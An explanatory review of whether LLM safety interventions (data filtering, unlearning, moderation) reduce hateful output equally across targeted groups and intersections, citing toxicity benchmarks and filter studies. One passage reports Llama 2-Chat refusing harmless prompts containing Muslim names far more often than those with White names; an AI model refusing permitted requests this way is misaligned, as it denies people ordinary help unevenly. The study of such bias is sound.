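# Do Safety Interventions Protect All Targeted Groups Equally, Including at Their Intersections?

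## What would equal protection mean, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. The collection includes hateful writing about Muslims, women, disabled people and many others, and the model can produce more of the same. Developers try to prevent this with safety interventions, and they often report the result as a single average of how much toxic text the model produces before and after. An average doesn't show whether the improvement reached every targeted group, meaning every group that hateful texts are about, or whether it reached people who belong to two such groups at once, such as Muslim women.

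Equal protection could mean that an intervention leaves the same small amount of hateful text about every group, or that it reduces hateful text equally for every group. It could also mean that a system's refusals don't block more harmless text about one group than another. An intervention can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a claim of equal protection is unclear unless it specifies the standard.

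### Four kinds of intervention

In data filtering, developers score the documents in a training collection before training the model and drop those that look hateful or of low quality. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this with an automatic toxicity score, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study one such scoring tool. If the score wrongly flags a harmless document, developers drop it too, and the model never learns from it.

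In safety fine-tuning, the developer trains a model further after its main training, using examples of good responses or people's preferences between responses, until it tends to refuse or avoid harmful output. Unlearning also changes a trained model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), but only to remove one chosen behavior or piece of knowledge.

A moderation filter is a separate classifier that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks or flags what it classifies as harmful, without changing the model's weights. Online platforms run similar filters on their users' posts. Some filters, such as OpenAI's moderation service, use a fixed list of categories, while others, such as Llama Guard, apply a written policy supplied by whoever installs them.

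Many products combine several of these steps, so a finished product's toxicity rate is little evidence about the effect of any one step. A study of an intervention therefore needs measurements from before and after it.

### From a prompt to a toxicity rate

Most measurements follow a procedure from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took about 100,000 sentence openings from English web text and had a model write 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher.

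They summarized the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of the 25 crosses the threshold. For GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that chance was 88% after toxic prompts and 48% after harmless ones. To compare groups, a researcher computes both figures separately for prompts that mention each group. The procedure has changed much less than the models since 2020. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, still sends GPT-2's continuations to Perspective.

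Several choices in this procedure affect the result. Both summary figures rise with the number of continuations, as *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual model, cautions about its own results. The threshold, which some studies set at 0.7, also matters. Jigsaw defines toxic comments as those that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. This is broader than hate, so a swearword in a sentence about Jewish people can raise the score without any hostility toward them. Classifiers also make different mistakes about different groups, so part of any gap between groups may come from the classifier.

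The instrument can also change between two measurements. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing each new version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts in 2023, 49% fewer counted as toxic. A developer who scored a model with the old version before an intervention and with the new version afterwards could have reported a large improvement even if the intervention had no effect. Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rerun the older measurements with it.

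### ToxiGen and its 13 groups

Much of the research on separate groups draws on one dataset, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022). It contains 274,186 short statements written by OpenAI's GPT-3, toxic and harmless in nearly equal numbers for each of 13 groups: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ+ people, women, people with mental disabilities and people with physical disabilities. For each statement, the researchers showed GPT-3 five sample sentences about one group, all hateful or all harmless, and collected the sentence it wrote next. About 98% of the statements contain no slur or swearword, so a list of banned words would miss nearly all the toxic ones.

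The labels are rough because a statement counts as toxic if its prompt was toxic. Annotators read a sample of 8,960 statements. Of those that GPT-3 had written in the ordinary way from toxic prompts, they judged only 58% toxic. The figure was 67% for statements it had written under a search procedure meant to fool a classifier. At least one annotator found a reference to the intended group in 70% of the ordinary statements and 78% of the others, so a toxicity rate "for Latinos" can include text that isn't about Latinos.

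The list of groups is also limited. It reflects the United States and deliberately omits dominant groups, so the dataset has no rates for White people or men to use as a comparison. Some groups include others, as Latinos include Mexicans. Each statement also has only one group label, even when it concerns more than one group. In one harmless statement, the narrator puts on a head scarf at 12 because her mother called it her duty as a woman. This concerns both Muslims and women, but it can be labeled with only one of them. Hartvigsen and colleagues say they did not cover combinations of groups.

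It also helps to distinguish between the people a text is about, the person who wrote it and the person who judged it. One statement in ToxiGen thanks MGTOW, a misogynistic men's group, and says the writer would not have made it without them. The speaker admires the group, whose hostility is directed at women. The annotators judged the text harmless, probably because they did not recognize the name. Of the 51 annotators, 57% described themselves as White, 10% as Black and 6% as LGBTQ+. Equal protection, as discussed here, concerns the target. The well-known finding that classifiers flag African American English too often concerns the speaker, and it does not show whether hate about Black people has gone down.

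### Four ways of being unequal

Suppose an intervention lowers the rate of toxic output about group A from 20% to 8% and about group B from 5% to 1%.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual toxicity | 8% | 1% | How much toxic text about the group remains? |
| Reduction in points | 12 | 4 | How many toxic texts per 100 outputs did the intervention prevent? |
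| Reduction as a share | 60% | 80% | How much of the original problem did it remove? |
| Over-blocking | not known | not known | How much harmless text does the group lose? |

Group A gains three times as much as Group B in points, but B gains more as a share of its starting level, and A is still worse off at the end. These statements are compatible, so a developer could report whichever sounds best. The comparison in points is probably the easiest to misuse, because B started at 5% and could never have gained more than 5 points. Residual toxicity is the closest measure of what members of a group face, while the share is the fairer test of how well the method worked on the material it was applied to.

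In real results, too, the comparison can depend on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2 on non-toxic web text, and its toxicity probability fell from 88% to 59% on toxic prompts and from 48% to 23% on harmless ones. The drop was larger for toxic prompts in percentage points (29 against 25) but larger for harmless prompts in relative terms (52% against 33%).

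In the example, the gap between the groups shrinks from 15 points to 7, yet A's rate goes from four times B's to eight times. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) describes the same pattern in infant mortality in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the gap between Black and White rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the Black rate went from 1.64 to 2.07 times the White rate. The ratio grows whenever the worse-off group's rate falls by a smaller proportion. If that group's rate starts at p and falls by the share a, and the other group's starts at q and falls by the share b, their ratio afterwards is p(1 − a) / q(1 − b), which is larger than p/q whenever a is smaller than b. Moonesinghe and Beckles count a shrinking gap as progress even when the ratio grows, but when both rates are falling, the disparity can disappear only if the ratio falls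 too.

Neither the gap nor the ratio is enough without the rates themselves. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) asked eight models that can read images to judge people from photographs of their faces. This is a different task from writing about groups, but gaps and ratios are calculated the same way. On healthcare questions, one model gave an unfavorable label to 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces, a gap of 0.8 points and a ratio of nine. Another gave one to 46.2% of women and 58.0% of men, a gap of 11.8 points and a ratio of 1.3. That second model, Llama 3.2 Vision, also had the smallest gap of any model on a separate measure, 0.7 points, because 99% of the time it assigned people of every group a role or status that the picture could not support.

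Measuring toxicity per 25 outputs instead of per output can even reverse which group gains more in percentage points. If the rates in the table are the chance that any single output is toxic, and outputs are independent, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 falls from 99.6% to 87.6% for group A and from 72.3% to 22.2% for group B. A's gain is still 12 points, but B's is now 50, although the model and the intervention are the same. Real outputs are not independent, so actual figures would differ, but rates per output should not be compared with rates per 25 outputs.

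Shares, however, are noisy when rates are low. With 100 outputs about group B, a fall from 5% to 1% means going from five toxic texts to one. One more toxic text after the intervention would lower B's reduction from 80% to 60%, the same as A's.

Over-blocking needs a separate test with harmless prompts. A system that refused every request mentioning either group would bring both toxicity rates to zero but be useless to both groups. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this problem in Llama 2-Chat, a family of models Meta released in 2023. They wrote 1,792 harmless prompts that contained a personal name, such as a request to finish a sentence about someone getting into a plane. Close to 0% of the answers were harmful. But the smallest model refused or deflected on safety grounds for 22% of prompts with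 Muslim names and 2% of those with White names, and the largest did so for 40% and 26%. An automatic toxicity classifier scored every output as non-toxic, so a study that measured only residual toxicity would have found nothing wrong.

### Averages and intersections

If an intervention cut toxicity from 20% to 8% for twelve of ToxiGen's groups and did nothing for the thirteenth, the average across groups would still fall to 8.9%, hiding the failure. If the average gives more weight to groups with more texts, a small group can have almost no effect on it. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize safety benchmarks that pool all attacks on minorities under one label, such as "Identity Hate". In their tests of 16 groups, the rate at which a single model resisted requests for hateful text varied by up to 42% depending on the group.

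How much the choice of summary matters depends on the data. *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition*, an analysis of 59 low- and middle-income countries, compared twelve combinations of measures and found similar results with all of them. Moonesinghe and Beckles calculated that the choice is more likely to cause problems when one group's rate is much smaller than the other's. This situation is common with toxicity.

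Reporting each group separately would expose the thirteenth group, but not necessarily an intersection. The classic argument comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who examined how American courts handled claims by Black women in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). In one case, five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were White. It dismissed the race claim, recommended joining it to another race case against the company, and refused to consider race and sex together.

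Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from either road, or cars from both, can hit the person in the middle. Black women may face the same discrimination as White women, the same discrimination as Black men, or both at once. Sometimes they face discrimination specific to Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Statisticians would call this last possibility an interaction effect, meaning the part of an intersection's outcome that remains after adding up the separate effects of its groups.

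The same thing can happen with a safety intervention. Suppose 10% of outputs about women and 10% of outputs about Muslims are toxic, and 40 of every 1,000 outputs about either group concern Muslim women. An intervention lowers the rate to 4% for everyone else but leaves it at 10% for Muslim women. The overall rate is then about 4.2% for both women and Muslims. Many evaluations don't check both groups, but even an auditor who did would see the same improvement for each and miss that the rate for Muslim women hadn't changed.

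The obvious remedy is to check Muslim women directly, but the sample may be too small to show whether the intervention protected them. The same problem arose in another of Crenshaw's cases, a suit against Hughes Helicopters. The court did not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove discrimination from figures on Black women alone. There were too few Black women in the relevant jobs for those figures to have proved her claim. The auditor has only 40 texts, of which four are toxic. The 95% confidence interval around that 10% runs from about 4% to 23%, so the auditor can barely distinguish a group that the intervention missed from the groups that it helped.

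## Whose text disappears when training data is filtered?

Filtering training data can change both how much text about a group a model is trained on and how hateful that text is. Removing hateful documents about Muslims leaves the model with fewer to imitate. But if the filter also removes memoirs, news reports and court rulings about Muslims, the model learns less about this group, and a test that only counts toxic outputs won't detect the loss. Researchers have measured lost text far more often than whether hateful output falls equally for every group.

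### How filters select text

The simplest filter is a word list. The best-known case is C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made from a 2019 web crawl. They removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs, but also "sex" and "porn". The filter doesn't consider context, so it removes pages on sex education along with pornography. It also misses hateful text that contains no listed word, like most of ToxiGen's.

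A toxicity classifier scores each document, and the developer drops everything that scores above a chosen threshold. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace the bias in these classifiers to the labeled comments used to train them. People direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in comments labeled toxic. Annotators who don't know African American English also often mistake it for abuse. The classifier then learns to treat the words themselves as evidence of toxicity.

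Suppose, for illustration, that "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of harmless ones, so its presence multiplies the odds of toxicity by six. A document that would otherwise have a 2% chance of being toxic then scores about 11% if it contains the word. That is still low, but a developer whose threshold is 10% would remove the document.

Quality classifiers remove pages that look too different from examples of good writing. The developer collects these examples, often from Wikipedia or from pages that Reddit users have linked to and upvoted, and trains a classifier to tell them apart from random web pages. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. Classifiers built this way tend to favor writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review. They can therefore reduce the amount of text by or about a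 group for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

### What the C4 word list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), so the removed documents were longer than average.

The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of 22 kinds of identity mention, mentions of sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. The researchers then read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The rest were the kind of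 material the list was meant to remove. These percentages are rough because they come from only 50 documents.

They found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures describe the texts' apparent writers, not the people the texts target, and depend on a dialect classifier built from tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same classifier to C4 and counted 447,032 African American English documents without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%.

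Deas and colleagues also had three native speakers read some of these documents. The readers found recognizable features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those above 0.9, where the classifier was most confident. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, so some of the apparent loss of African American English is probably a loss of spam.

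The disparity extends beyond word lists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 of them favored White-aligned English over African American English. The study compared average scores, so it shows the direction of the bias but not how many documents a developer would lose.

### Loss, perplexity and the models of 2021

Researchers usually test whether missing text affects the finished model by measuring how well the model predicts text about each group. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/10, its loss is 2.3 and its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were choosing at random among ten equally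 likely options. Lower values of both mean better predictions, and adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used loss to test data filtering directly. They trained one model on all of C4 and three more after removing documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Perspective rated only 0.6% of C4 as more likely toxic than not (a score of 0.5 or higher), so even the mildest filter removed about 25 times that many documents. With thresholds this low, a small change in score caused by an identity word can determine whether a document is kept.

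The filters reduced toxicity. With the strictest one, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations fell from 87% to 41% after toxic prompts and from 44% to 17% after harmless ones. But the models also became worse at predicting text, and more so for some groups than others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412). Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, filtering did the most harm to predictions about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted sentences about this group best, with a loss of 3.46 against 3.68 for European Americans, so an audit that checked only the groups it handled badly would have missed the harm.

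A large gap in loss is good evidence that a filter has hurt one group more, but a small gap is weak evidence that it hasn't. Welbl and colleagues prove that loss can miss this kind of harm when a classifier rejects some of a model's outputs, and they expect a similar problem with data filtering. If every text has at least a probability ε of being accepted, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than −ln(ε)/n per token. A classifier that rejected 99% of all 100-token texts about women would therefore add at most 0.046 per token to the loss.

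Xu and colleagues reported much larger differences in the same year, but for a method that leaves the training data alone. PPLM (short for "plug and play language models") uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations while it writes. With PPLM, the perplexity of GPT-2 rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, which correspond to increases in loss of about 0.74 and 1.46. Even the method that Xu and colleagues call "filtering" works on outputs, keeping the least toxic of ten continuations that the model writes.

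The closest their experiments came to data filtering was further training on non-toxic comments. They argue that the bias comes from the labeled data and would affect any method that relies on it. Their paper therefore helps explain why filters go wrong, but the factors of 2.1 and 4.3 can't be used to estimate the effect of data filtering.

### Seven filters and four groups of people

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026; first circulated in 2025) is the broadest comparison of filters so far. It starts with 55 technical reports on language models and sorts the methods for keeping harmful text out of training data into eight types. These include word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers, as well as using only trusted sources, blocking listed websites, and having people help choose or write the data.

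They then tested seven filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software picked out people's names and matched them with Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, which gave each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" people include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They ran every filter on the text that mentioned these people and counted the mentions each filter would remove.

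| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering (average per sample) | 22,185 | 5,292 | 85,276 | 15,272 |
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
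| profanity-check classifier | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 33.4% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always hit women hardest. For the Shutterstock list, FastText and profanity-check this is clearly right. Both groups of women lost more than either group of men, and profanity-check removed Western women at four times the rate of Western men. Hatebase is a partial fit, because post-colonial women lost the most but Western women lost slightly less than post-colonial men. Perspective barely fits at all. The difference between 0.13% and 0.11% amounts to about four mentions out of 22,185, and post-colonial women fared the same as men. (They had the highest rate of the four groups under only one filter, so being a woman and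 being post-colonial did not simply add up.)

The two quality classifiers show the opposite pattern, and they removed far more text. Stranisci and Hardmeier set them aside because they are poor at finding toxicity. The Wikipedia version kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that other filters had flagged, and the OpenWebText version kept 69%. This is a fair reason when studying what happens to women when developers filter for harmful text, but a weaker one when studying who is left in the data. The OpenWebText classifier removed about 38,000 mentions of Western men per sample, compared with about 2,000 for the Shutterstock list.

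Before filtering, women made up 21.5% of all mentions. Going by the table, that share would fall to 21.2% after the Shutterstock list and rise to 24.7% after the OpenWebText classifier. The harm filters removed mentions of women at higher rates, but only the OpenWebText classifier changed the balance between women and men substantially. It also discarded a third of the mentions of women.

Queer slang is another case where quality filters may matter more than toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of such slang, compared each term's scores from the filters of Dolma, an open collection of training data, with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing the term. Terms with lower quality scores were harder for the model to predict, while toxicity scores had no significant relationship with prediction. This is only a correlation, and unusual slang might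 be hard to predict and score low on quality even if no filter had removed any of it.

The amount of text removed also depends heavily on the threshold. Perspective looks almost harmless in the table because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only sentences scoring 0.8 or higher. Welbl and colleagues used the same service with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 and removed between 15% and 78% of their documents.

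Pornography is probably part of the reason the harm filters flag women more often than men. Among Western women whose mentions were flagged, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common occupations of Western women in the samples overall. Among post-colonial women, "model" was one of the most frequently flagged occupations. Men's occupations were much the same in the flagged text as in the unfiltered text. A developer may have good reasons to drop pornographic pages, and dropping them could weaken a model's association between women and sex, but the counts don't separate those pages from harmless text about the same women.

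Some removals were plain mistakes. "Married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, so a filter meant to catch racism and misogyny could remove an ordinary sentence from a biography. The most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list included "dick", which presumably led to the removal of some text that mentioned men with that name.

### Text that names nobody

Stranisci and Hardmeier count named people, which is a weakness when studying hate. Someone who writes hatefully about Muslims usually writes about "Muslims" and needn't name a Muslim who has a Wikipedia page. The method misses such group names, as well as nationalities, pronouns and private individuals. Its four groups leave out religion, disability and sexual orientation, and Wikipedia covers Westerners and men more fully than others.

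A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), added words for gender and nationality. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The rates were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans.

The researchers calculated these rates only from sentences that at least one of their four filters had already flagged, so the rates don't measure how likely a sentence about each group is to be removed. Suppose the filters flag 10 of every 1,000 sentences about Central Americans, all of them for sexual words, and 100 of every 1,000 about Western Europeans, 46 of them for sexual words. By this method, the word list's rates would be 100% and 46%, but it would actually remove 1% of the sentences about Central Americans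 and 4.6% of those about Western Europeans. The published figures show what kind of filter catches text about each group, but not which group loses more of its text.

Hatebase flagged 3.5% of the transgender sentences and 5.7% of the cisgender ones, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its list of slurs lacking words about transgender people. A developer who combined Hatebase with a word list that filters sexual vocabulary could drop harmless text about transgender people while keeping hateful text about them.

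Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. One of the sentences described how listeners in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman who sang about sex. A word list can easily remove this sort of text about an intersection. The 88.5% is not the filters' general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Agreement between the two students was moderate.

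### Does hateful output fall evenly?

To find out whether filtering protects groups equally, researchers need to train models with and without the filter and compare what they write about each group. They can't tell from counts of deleted text, because a group could lose a lot of text and still be the target of less hate, or the reverse.

The closest experiment is again by Welbl and colleagues, who used tweets in two dialects as prompts. With their strictest data filter, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 72% to 22% for prompts in African American English and from 59% to 14% for prompts in White-aligned English. The drop for African American English was larger in percentage points (50 against 45) but smaller relative to the starting rate (69% against 76%), and its prompts were still more likely to get toxic continuations.

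In human ratings, by contrast, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned ones. With only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, the difference between 0.02 and 0.04 is well within the margin of error. The remaining gap on the automatic measure may therefore reflect bias in Perspective. The experiment also divides prompts by the writer's dialect, so it provides little evidence about how well the people targeted by hateful text are protected.

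The same paper also suggests how an evaluation by target group could go wrong. After the strictest filtering, 30% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most high-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models to be harmless. A developer relying on Perspective could therefore wrongly conclude that filtering had failed to protect gay people, when the word itself had caused many of the remaining high scores.

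Removing toxic text from training data may make a model harder to steer away from toxicity later. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers trained small models with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for hateful posts, and then steered the models away from toxicity as they generated text. With steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained on clean data. The proposed explanation is that training on toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to suppress. If that's right, a filter that removes hate about some groups more thoroughly than others could also make later interventions work unevenly. Nobody has shown this, and the paper reports only average toxicity on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, not results for each group.

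As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained the same model on filtered and unfiltered data and compared its hateful output about each targeted group. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect of filters on the finished models to future work.

Outsiders can't easily run the comparison for commercial models, because developers disclose so little. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, which mostly covers models released up to 2024, found no described method for filtering harmful text for ten models, among them GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. In its Gemini report, Google said only that it filtered harmful content according to its policies. Dolma's developers, by contrast, published their filters and checked how their toxicity classifier handled different English dialects. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering out dangerous biological knowledge, found that even developers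 who say they filter for safety, such as OpenAI with its open-weight gpt-oss models, did not describe their method, how much text they removed or the measured effect on what the model can do.

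## Does unlearning remove hate against every group to the same degree?

Unlike data filtering, unlearning can fix a model that has already been trained. The developer collects a forget set of examples of text the model should stop producing, and often a retain set of ordinary text it should still handle well. Some methods have cut average toxicity by about four-fifths. It is much less clear whether toxicity falls by a similar amount for every group, because most studies publish only the average, and one that compares several groups shows the results only as charts.

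### Three ways to change the weights

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. In training, a program computes the loss on a text and works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This is the gradient, ∇L. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and η is the step size. To unlearn hate, the developer applies the training update to hateful text with the sign flipped, θ ← θ + η∇L(θ), so that each step makes the model less likely to write such text. The loss has no upper limit, and the formula does not protect the model's other abilities. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, found the method unstable and reported that two passes through the forget set, the text to be unlearned,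 could be enough to break a model. A variant called NegGrad+ therefore minimizes β·L(retain) − (1 − β)·L(forget), with β between 0 and 1, so that every step also improves predictions of ordinary text.

To unlearn hate by subtracting a task vector, a developer first trains a copy of the model on hateful text and records how much each weight changes. This list of changes is the task vector, τ = θ(hateful copy) − θ(original). The unlearned model is θ(original) − λτ, where λ sets the strength of the subtraction. For example, if training on hateful text moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, that weight is 0.47 in the unlearned model when λ = 1. The method assumes that reversing the changes that made the copy more hateful will make the original less hateful.

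RMU, short for "representation misdirection for unlearning", works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. The developer picks a random direction u and a scale c, then trains the model to minimize the sum of two losses, L(forget) + α·L(retain):

- L(forget) is the average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hateful text, where h(t) is the hidden state at a chosen layer.
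- L(retain) is the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of ordinary text, where h₀(t) is the hidden state in the original model.

The first loss pushes the hidden states for hateful text toward a meaningless point, so later layers get little usable information from them. The second loss keeps the hidden states for ordinary text where they were.

### When one group dominates the forget set

Developers usually put hate about all groups into a single forget set, and the larger groups then have more influence on the result. Suppose 90% of the texts are about group A and 10% about group B, and write g(A) and g(B) for the gradients on hateful text about each. The gradient for the whole set is 0.9·g(A) + 0.1·g(B). After one small step of gradient ascent, the loss on hateful text rises by approximately

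- η(0.9·g(A)·g(A) + 0.1·g(A)·g(B)) for group A, and
- η(0.9·g(A)·g(B) + 0.1·g(B)·g(B)) for group B.

The product g(A)·g(B) measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If both have length 1 and nothing in common, the loss rises nine times as fast for A as for B. If their product is 0.5, the increases are 0.95η and 0.55η, and if the gradients are identical, B gains as much as A. A small group can therefore do well if hate about it resembles hate about larger groups, but hate with its own vocabulary and stereotypes may survive. (The same overlap is why unlearning hate against women could change what a model writes about race and religion.)

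Real datasets often represent groups unevenly. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) introduces a dataset of texts labeled by toxicity and targeted group, in which disability is the rarest target. The share of texts that are toxic also ranges from 33% for those about Native Americans to 75% for those about Black people.

*Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* reports that when the data to forget comes mostly from one ethnicity or gender, the model's performance for that group gets worse. The group targeted by the most hateful text in the forget set could therefore get both the largest reduction in hate and the largest drop in performance.

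### Splitting the hate by group

*Split, Unlearn, Merge* (Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called SPUNGE. It splits the hateful text to be unlearned by targeted group, applies an unlearning method to a fresh copy of the model for each part, and merges the copies into one model.

The merging step determines how much of each group's unlearning remains in the final model. For each copy, the procedure calculates how far the weights have moved from the original and keeps only the largest changes. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Suppose five copies changed a weight by +0.05, +0.04, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.06. The total is positive, so the merged model gets the average of the three positive changes, +0.04. This stops the copies from canceling each other out. But if the changes for one group often have the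 opposite sign from the total, merging could discard much of what reduced hate about that group.

The researchers used two models from 2023, Zephyr-7B-beta and Meta's Llama 2 7B. From the 8,960 ToxiGen statements that annotators had rated, they kept those with a toxicity rating of at least 3 out of 5 that were about five of the 13 groups: Mexican people, women, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and people with physical disabilities. They then had the models complete toxic and harmless ToxiGen prompts and used a classifier to count the toxic completions.

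| Model and method | Toxic completions | Reduction in points | Reduction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 20.48% | – | – |
| RMU | 14.61% | 5.9 | 29% |
| RMU with SPUNGE | 9.89% | 10.6 | 52% |
| Task vector | 5.65% | 14.8 | 72% |
| Task vector with SPUNGE | 3.88% | 16.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2, original | 15.95% | – | – |
| Task vector | 4.26% | 11.7 | 73% |
| Task vector with SPUNGE | 2.96% | 13.0 | 81% |

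The paper's reported gain of up to 32% is relative to the same unlearning method without splitting, not to the original model. Toxicity was 14.61% without splitting and 9.89% with SPUNGE. The choice of unlearning method mattered more than splitting. Subtracting a single task vector reduced Zephyr's toxicity more than RMU combined with SPUNGE did.

Part of the gain may have nothing to do with groups. For Zephyr's task vectors, Kadhe and colleagues used a learning rate (the η above) five times as high in the split version, because each part contained less text. In another experiment, they split a forget set into subtle and explicit toxicity rather than by group. Llama 2's toxicity on ToxiGen was 8.42% without this split and 4.81% with it, a drop of 43%. Splitting therefore seems to help even when it isn't done by group. The paper doesn't include a random split, which would have shown whether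 the categories matter.

Averages also hide a side effect of unlearning. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 15.0% to 8.1% with the plain task vector and to 9.5% with SPUNGE, but its mean score on ten general benchmarks changed by less than one point.

The paper's most direct evidence on equal protection is a comparison of the five groups in its appendix. The results appear only as radar plots (charts with one axis per group), with no table of rates, so readers can't calculate exactly how much toxicity fell for each group, which group benefited least, or whether splitting reduced the differences between groups. According to the accompanying text, SPUNGE reduced toxicity for all five groups on Llama 2, but only for "most" of them on Zephyr. The text doesn't name the exceptions.

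At least one group on Zephyr therefore seems to have gained nothing from splitting, although the overall rate fell by almost a third with both unlearning methods. The table is consistent with this. If all five groups had a rate of 5.65% with the plain task vector, and splitting lowered four of them to 3.44% but left the fifth unchanged, the average would be 3.88%, the same as the published figure.

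Even exact rates for these five groups would leave out the other eight in ToxiGen. SPUNGE's forget set had no part for Black, Asian or Jewish people, for example, and the appendix has no separate results for them. The forget set, the test prompts and the classifier's training data all came from ToxiGen, so the experiment provides little evidence about hate written in a different style. ToxiGen also gives each statement only one group label, so a hateful statement about Muslim women could go into the part for Muslims or the part for women, but not both.

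### Harmless text about the same group
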